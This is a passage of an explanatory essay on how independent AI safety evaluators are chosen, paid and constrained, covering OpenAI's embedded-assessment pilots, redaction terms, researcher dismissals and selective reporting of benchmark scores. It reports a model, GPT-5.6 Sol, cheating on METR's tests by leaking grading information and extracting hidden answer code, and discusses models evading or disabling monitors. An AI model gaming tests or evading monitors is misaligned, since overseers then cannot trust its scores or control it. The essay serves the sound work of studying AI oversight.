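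The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. On average, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their valuation was $4.2 million below the professors'. The sellers' agents underestimated their bias too. The researchers didn't ask the professional auditors in the first experiment these questions, so this evidence comes from amateurs.

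The private valuations did not differ significantly according to whether agents received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, agents on a flat fee favoured their client despite having no financial reason to. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and some never met their client. The bias persisted, and agents who never met their client were not significantly less biased than the rest.

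This seems to conflict with the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed. The difference is probably that an auditor who writes down a reading he never took knows he is lying, so he can stop when his incentives change. An auditor who sincerely overvalues her client's company can't stop so easily, even for a bonus. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised them.

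Much of the work of AI evaluators is more like the valuation than the smoke reading. They have to judge whether they have tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether a safeguard is good enough. A flat fee won't stop them from seeing such questions from the developer's point of view. It would probably help more if they thought of someone else as their client, such as a regulator or the public, and if a second team reached its own view before seeing theirs.

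### Company-sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in which Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies more often found that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also favoured the product more often, with a risk ratio of 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to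 show whether sponsorship mattered.

Sloppy methods don't seem to be the cause. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on most standard checks for bias. The sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias.

A more innocent explanation is that sponsored trials may involve more promising products, since a company has little reason to pay for a trial of a product it expects to fail. That could account for some or all of the difference in results. But the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). More promising products are a poor explanation for this finding, because a better drug doesn't make researchers describe their own data less accurately.

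The innocent explanation is also less convincing for AI. A drug company can drop a weak product before the trial, but an AI developer usually tests whatever model it is about to release. The developer can still choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

Cochrane has also studied conflicts of interest among people who review other researchers' studies, a role similar to that of an outside reviewer of a developer's risk report. Reviews whose authors had financial ties to drug or device companies reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews (risk ratio 1.98, 1.26 to 3.11). Two studies compared the results of the two groups of reviews and found no evidence of a difference. So the bias seems to enter mainly when authors interpret their results. In an AI safety report, that would be the step from the test scores to the claim that a model is safe enough.

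### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

The leading proposal for AI would keep the auditors private and let developers choose them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check for them. Each developer would hire a licensed verifier, which could lose its licence if it failed to deliver those outcomes.

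The versions differ in how much pressure they put on developers. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulator impose real penalties, while Fathom's version would not. Fathom's scheme would also be voluntary, and developers who joined would get partial protection from lawsuits. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

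Supporters make three main arguments, which AI Frontiers sets out before criticising the scheme:

- Private specialists are closer to the technology than legislators and government agencies, who understand these systems less well than the companies building them.
- Verifiers can update their tests as models change, while rules that a government fixes in advance soon go out of date.
- Competition between verifiers will push them to develop better tests.

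Expertise and the ability to update tests quickly are good reasons to use private specialists, but they don't show that the developer should choose the specialist. A verifier is just as expert, and can update its tests just as fast, if a public body assigns it.

Only the argument from competition depends on developers being able to choose their verifier, and evidence from finance casts doubt on it. Scholl recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans and took their business elsewhere if an agency wouldn't give the top grade. The government had certified these agencies too. He expects AI verifiers to compete in the same way, by offering the quickest and cheapest check that the rules allow. Buyers of AI might not object, because some of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

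Competition can also improve ratings, depending on who pays the competitors. CFA Institute (2014), summarising earlier research, reports that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began covering the same companies. When Fitch entered as a third agency paid by issuers, the existing agencies' ratings became less informative and more favourable to issuers. A new AI verifier would probably make other verifiers more rigorous if customers or insurers hired it, and more lenient if developers did.

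Auditors' concern for their reputation offers some protection. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors have more reason to protect their names in a market with only a few of them, and they found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat. They add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without oversight. Likewise, the threat of losing a licence deters a verifier only if the licensing body is likely to discover a bad audit, and the Gujarat regulator could not do so until somebody began re-checking the readings.

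### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers would replace the verifiers with compulsory insurance covering developers' liability for harm their models might cause. An insurer that was too trusting would have to pay claims out of its own capital, so it would have a reason to send in tough evaluators and charge careful developers less.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, thinks that insurers could bring about more auditing even without a law. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he expects insurers to demand independent evaluations before they cover businesses that rely heavily on AI, and large customers to demand them before they buy. (The institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from this.)

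Like an investor who pays for a bond rating, an insurer loses money if the risk is higher than it thought, which makes it a better choice than the developer to pay the auditor. But its interests differ somewhat from the public's. It needs to know whether the premium covers the claims it is likely to pay, and it may prefer not to share what it learns with its rivals.

The bigger problem is the size of the losses. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has little reason to investigate what separates the two. An insurer could also collect premiums for years before a rare disaster tested its judgment. Scholl makes the same point about the rating agencies, whose penalties for bad work were bound to come late and be too small to threaten their survival. Insurance therefore looks most promising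 for harms that are fairly common and not too large, such as fraud or faulty software, rather than for the rare and very large catastrophes that most AI safety cases deal with.

### A common fund that assigns the evaluator

The pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours comes closest to the Gujarat reform, but only if the fund also picks the evaluator. Otherwise developers could still look for an evaluator likely to favour them, as Duflo and colleagues say plants would have done.

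Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition meant to drive verifiers to improve. Rewarding accuracy might give them another reason to improve. Auditors in Gujarat couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. An AI fund could likewise assign more work to evaluators who find problems that others miss.

A reward for accurate AI evaluations would need careful design. In Gujarat, the best-paid auditors were those who agreed most closely with the re-check. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to complete 55% of a set of hacking tasks, and re-checkers using the same model and tasks get only 30%. The evaluator has shown that the model can do more than the re-checkers found, but a bonus for agreement would penalize the evaluator for the difference. It would also encourage everyone to stick to the same standard tests. It would be better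 to reward evaluators for demonstrating dangerous abilities that another team can reproduce.

The fund would also need a way to match evaluators to developers in a small field. Some assessments, such as whether a model could help make a biological weapon, require specialist skills. The fund could choose at random among evaluators who have those skills and no serious ties to the developer, and keep them in place for a few years so that they have time to learn the company's systems. In some specialities, only one or two evaluators might qualify.

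Whoever re-checks an audit should also have nothing to gain from the developer. The colleges that re-checked readings in Gujarat were certified to audit a different class of plants, so the plants in the study could not become their clients. University laboratories or government institutes that developers don't fund could re-check AI audits.

The fund can't provide access by itself. If Bonsall is right that paying clients share more, a developer may be less forthcoming with an evaluator it didn't choose. A law would then have to guarantee the access that evaluators now get by contract.

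### Testing by the government

A government body doesn't need fees or repeat business from developers, and it can examine secret material that a private firm shouldn't hold. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models before release. But a government can lack expertise, as supporters of private verifiers say, and it can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. These supporters could add that a single official tester gives the industry only one body to win over.

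In Gujarat, the court created the private audit system because it thought the regulator's own inspections were failing. Duflo and colleagues say that the problem of getting accurate information can arise inside a regulator as well as among private auditors.

Critics already see signs of capture in the UK institute. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, points out that the institute's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI and that other senior staff came from leading developers. A reader replied that people also move between Wall Street and its regulators, because few have the expertise, and that it would be fairer to criticise particular decisions. That is reasonable, but outsiders mostly can't see the evidence behind those decisions.

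Governments can oversee AI testing without doing all of it themselves. In the Gujarat experiment, private firms did most of the measuring, independent colleges re-checked a fifth of it, and the regulator kept the power to punish. A government that did the same for AI would need enough experts to run the re-checks and understand the results, but far fewer than it would need to test every model itself. It would also have to be willing to act on what the audits found. The Gujarat plants that were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit and did not clean up.

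### Whether evaluation shifts the burden of proof

The main objection in the ControlAI adviser's essay would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. The adviser argues that when experts warn that a technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to prove that it won't. On this view, evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting development go ahead unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK institute says that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. The adviser also argues that testing draws money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws, and that without them nobody has to act on a worrying result.

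Readers of the essay replied that laws on AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. One reader thought evaluators had helped to get them passed, and another said legislators find it easier to require evaluations if organisations can already carry them out. Readers also replied that the burden of proof was on the public to begin with, since most legal systems let companies sell what no law forbids. One compared this with American drug regulation. Manufacturers could once sell almost anything, and Congress tightened the rules in stages. It did not require proof that a new drug was effective as well as safe until 1962, after a disaster had caused an outcry.

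These replies show only that evaluation can lead to stricter rules. After a run of reassuring test results, legislators could just as well conclude that no law is needed, especially if people take "we found no dangerous ability" to mean "the model is safe".

Who bears the burden of proof depends largely on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If developers can ignore the audit scheme, the model goes on sale despite an inconclusive audit. If the law forbids release until an auditor has accepted the developer's safety case, an inconclusive audit stops the release because the developer has failed to show that the model is safe. The second rule puts the burden on the developer, as the essay wants, but it also gives the developer far more to gain from a lenient auditor. Stricter rules therefore make it more important that the developer doesn't choose the auditor.

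## Who controls what an outside evaluator may see and publish

A contract between an AI developer and its evaluator currently determines what the evaluator can examine and publish. Even if a common fund chose the evaluators and paid them fairly, the developer would still control its own offices, computers and staff. Readers see only the final report, and information can be omitted at every stage before it.

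On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Apollo and Transluce have published many of the terms of their engagements.

### From the agreed scope to the published report

An engagement starts with an agreement on scope, meaning which questions the evaluator will answer about which models. Apollo is looking for subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models undermining the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to them or their successors. OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to check:

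- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed in public about how much Apollo would see. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI meant to give. Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

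If Meinke is right, Apollo could show at most that one part of one model's training created no incentive for subversion. That would provide almost no evidence about the other three claims. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. A reader who saw only the headline "Apollo finds no incentive for subversion" would not know how little training Apollo had examined.

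OpenAI then approves the Transluce staff who will take part. If it rejected one of Transluce's experts, the questions that expert would have asked might never come up. Transluce has promised to report refused access, but that promise doesn't specifically cover refused staff.

What an outside evaluator can see depends on time as well as permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledged had far worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. The team could therefore have missed something important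 even if OpenAI hid nothing.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, because documents don't show them what they have failed to ask about. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said that employees help evaluators find their own blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

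Apollo can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks because it raised too many false alarms. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If those two weeks fall outside the period Apollo is allowed to examine, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitoring system was off.

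Such a rule is reasonable because an employee may be guessing or misremembering, and an attestation commits the company to what was said. But the rule also gives OpenAI a veto over any fact that only its staff know.

An evaluator knows which findings it can't use before it drafts its report. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it has agreed not to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. It will examine at least one such model, and if that model were the most deceptive one tested, the public report would still omit its results. A favourable report will therefore be evidence about OpenAI's released models and the tests OpenAI runs on them, but not about the models it uses internally.

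OpenAI reviews Apollo Research's draft before publication and can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. The conclusion may then be published without that evidence, so readers have to trust Apollo's judgment.

The public version of an evaluation can contain far less than the full one. In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. It made sense to keep the details private, since they could have helped an agent or an attacker get past the monitor, but marking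 where OpenAI had cut something would seldom reveal a weakness. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. They also told readers that they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually uses.

### METR's note on independence

A developer can have more power over a report than it uses. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that opened with a note on independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required METR to submit the post for review and approval because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

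METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not rule on METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR said the review had not led it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was by then public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on.

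OpenAI's right to block mattered because METR relied heavily on what OpenAI had told it. METR's own measurement of Sol's abilities was too uncertain to support firm conclusions. It based its judgment that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was also reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, but it knew about those incidents from OpenAI. METR added that a traditional test before release can't show whether models are just getting better at evading the monitors, because finding out takes deep access to internal systems.

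METR's statement that it changed nothing of substance is good evidence about this one report, as is OpenAI's approval of a post that openly described OpenAI's power to block parts of it. METR also published some unwelcome facts, including that Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. But METR's overall conclusion suited OpenAI. The informal understanding has not yet faced a harder test, such as a finding that would delay an important release, and METR could not enforce it if OpenAI changed its mind.

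METR still thinks the arrangement was worthwhile. Developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and METR considers it very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It also prefers to experiment with these evaluations before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship. These are fair reasons to work under such terms, provided that readers can see what the terms are.

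### What OpenAI can withhold in the four pilots

The table compares the terms of the four pilots. The details for Transluce come mainly from Transluce itself, and those for Apollo mainly from statements that thezvi quotes and from press reports. The details for METR and Goodfire come mostly from OpenAI's announcement. A dash means that these sources don't mention a term, though the contract may include one.

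| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks from early December 2026 | — |
| Pay from OpenAI | — | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Access | Code, data, training results and partly trained versions of models, within agreed claims, models and periods | Partly trained versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Internal workings of models, including during training |
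| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Attestation of what staff say | Needed unless Apollo can establish the point independently | — | — | — |
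| Unreleased models | Can examine selected ones | — | Can examine at least one, but can't publish results on internal-only models | — |
| Appeal to the board's committee | — | — | Yes, after OpenAI's own staff or directly | — |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well.)

Press accounts of Apollo's terms differ. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives the same three grounds, but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company. Mother Jones left out that concession, which makes the terms look harsher than they are. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation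 has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

Those grounds limit what Apollo can see. Under a separate rule on what Apollo can publish, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI has therefore kept the right to withhold both raw material and evidence for a stated reason, but not just because the material looks bad.

The concession has some value because Apollo can object if OpenAI offers no other reason. But an unfavourable record from inside a developer will usually be confidential as well. For example, a log of a model trying to disable its monitor would also reveal how the monitor works, so OpenAI would have a genuine security reason to withhold it. An outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI withheld it for that reason.

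Someone who could see both the log and OpenAI's explanation would be better able to judge. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's findings in full, so OpenAI's managers can't use redaction to hide a problem from the board.

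The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, although Transluce describes it as independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the committee may oversee the company's decisions about whether its safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore hear a complaint about evidence for a decision it had already overseen, and the public would still have only the redacted report.

### What a refusal can tell readers

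A report that can't include everything can at least state who paid, what access the evaluator did and didn't get, and who could change the text. Apollo calls its right to publish this information "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will use AEF-1, a published standard for such disclosures.

Suppose Apollo is checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It asks for records from September, October and November. OpenAI supplies September's records and refuses to share the rest. Apollo finds no attempts in the September records and reports that result and the refusal.

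Whatever OpenAI's motives were, a reader can infer that Apollo's evidence covers one of the three months and that the claim depends on OpenAI's own statements for the other two. A reader can also infer that Apollo thought the missing records were relevant enough to request, which is useful because Apollo knows OpenAI's systems better than the reader does.

OpenAI's refusal to share the records doesn't show that a model attempted subversion in October or November. The records may have contained customers' code, or OpenAI may have been unable to extract them in time. If OpenAI refuses such records to every evaluator, readers can infer little from this refusal about those two months. The refusal is more worrying if OpenAI normally shares them and withheld only the two months in which staff had reported an incident. The statement "OpenAI declined this request" would be much more useful if it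 included OpenAI's reason and any alternative it offered, such as letting Apollo search the records under supervision.

A declined attestation is harder to interpret. The reader learns that Apollo wanted OpenAI to confirm something an employee had said, and that OpenAI wouldn't. The employee might have been mistaken, in which case OpenAI was right to decline, or might have revealed a serious problem. Unless Apollo can at least name the subject, the reader can't tell which conclusion to doubt.

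A report that lists no refusals is also little reassurance. The evaluator may not have asked for records it expected OpenAI to refuse, or the contract may already have ruled them out. The prospect of a published refusal gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, but also to settle awkward questions earlier, while negotiating the scope. According to Meinke, Apollo lost access because of how OpenAI interpreted the scope, and a list of individual refusals might not include that kind of loss. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it couldn't assess, which should reveal some of these gaps.

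### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI had promised more access than these pilots provide. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access" to its internal systems. In the November announcement, which ITPro quotes, OpenAI instead offered access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

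Transluce said its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo had said before the December dispute that its terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Von Arx noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. Most employees would struggle to do their jobs if they could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read their messages.

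METR's pilot is also narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October, a broad survey of misalignment to assess how badly a developer's AI agents might plausibly behave. METR wrote that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the pilot was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR will start with a single training run, OpenAI's largest of that type so far, and can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

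Outside proposals went further on timing too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators on a six-week visit can't see what happens after they leave. The paper also recommended that assessments cover model alignment, the monitoring of agents inside the company, and those agents' permissions. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

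Some critics think OpenAI is backing away from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

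OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the narrowness of METR's assessment, thought the pilots were reasonable if they led to broader ones later.

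Reuters has reported that developers also worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That concern justifies background checks and tight control of devices. In the July and August exercise, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on site with OpenAI staff present and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They still had what they called a deep level of access and found several new vulnerabilities. Security is a weaker reason to keep an engagement short or to limit which employees a vetted evaluator can question.

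So the November pilots do not keep Altman's promise, though they may be a useful start. Six weeks before they were announced, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even generous access may not help much if employees are afraid to talk, as Balesni said his former colleagues were. On 8 October 2026 Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its staff.

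Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

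Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He added in the letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He called the stated grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

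Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the alleged misconduct was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went further but did not publicly specify what else they did. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

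Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about handling information while believing their work required it. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has a reason to defend its decision. The company may also have evidence it can't publish without exposing confidential material or other people.

If Korbak's former colleagues don't know which of his dealings with METR broke the rules, their safest choice is to say little to any evaluator. Apollo's terms make talking even riskier for anyone not on the approved list, because OpenAI would learn of the approach before a proper conversation could begin.

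A statement of conditions can't fully correct for this, because Apollo can list the requests OpenAI refused but not the conversations employees were too afraid to start. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff clear written rules about what they can tell evaluators and letting any employee contact an evaluator confidentially.

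## How a safety report can mislead by leaving things out

Whoever writes a safety report decides which results, conditions and doubts to include. Readers fill the gaps by assuming that the published score is the only one the testers got, that the testers tried hard, that the tested model is the one on sale, and that any serious incident or objection would have been mentioned. These assumptions are reasonable, and no report could be short without them. A report misleads when one of them is false and readers have no reason to suspect it from the text.

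### Three time horizons for one model

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. On one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden grading tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

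METR calculated the horizon in three ways, depending on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | — |

How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its 50% time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the testers discard the three cheated tasks, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. That also puts the horizon above 20 hours, but the estimate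 is based on seven tasks instead of ten.

Someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would conclude that Sol can handle about a day and a half of skilled work, while someone who saw only the 270-hour figure would think it could handle almost seven weeks of full-time work and might expect it to run a research project alone. The 71-hour figure, a little under two working weeks, lies between them, but its interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

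METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, and it treats every task on which Sol cheated as one that Sol couldn't have solved honestly. The highest gives Sol credit for tasks it didn't really solve, and is far beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have got different figures from the same model.

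METR could have followed its standard method exactly, published only the 11.3-hour estimate with its confidence interval, and still misled its readers. The interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and excludes both of the other estimates because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the scoring rule. A developer would prefer the 11.3-hour estimate when arguing that Sol is too weak to be dangerous, but the 270-hour estimate when selling it to software companies.

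### Choosing among private tests

A developer with many versions of a model can test them all and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. These scores reflect how much people like a model's answers and have little to do with safety, but a developer could choose which safety test results to publish in the same way.

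The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in the first three months of 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. A reader who saw only the public leaderboard would have assumed that Meta had entered one model and reported its result.

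Privately testing several variants of a model can raise the published score in two ways. Scores depend partly on luck, since different people vote on different questions, so the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. The variants also differ in ways that voters notice, and the developer can release whichever one suits the test.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They used Cohere's models to look for both effects. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

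Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It said the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. By its own analysis, a developer gained about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

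Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena adds that the result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The effect of luck probably does fade as people keep voting.

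But the margin of error doesn't answer the first worry, because random variation is what lets a developer benefit from keeping the higher of two early scores. New votes don't remove the second advantage either, since a variant that suits Arena's voters will go on pleasing them. Arena approves of this because it thinks a test should help developers find their best model. That is fair to developers, but it means that a gap between two companies' scores may partly reflect how many variants each of them tried. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena didn't address this point in its first reply. Arena didn't dispute the count of 27 in its list of corrections.

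Arena has since said that it will mark a score as provisional if the developer tested more than 10 variants at once. The mark would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It would alert readers to heavy private testing but not show how the other variants scored. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

A developer can also enter a version that it never releases. In April 2025 Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, and users were confused because they preferred some of the models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which may explain their confusion. A reader who saw only the ranking would have believed that the second-place model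 was available to anyone. Safety test results likewise go out of date if the developer retrains the model after the test or removes a safeguard before release.

### How hard the testers tried, and what counted as a pass

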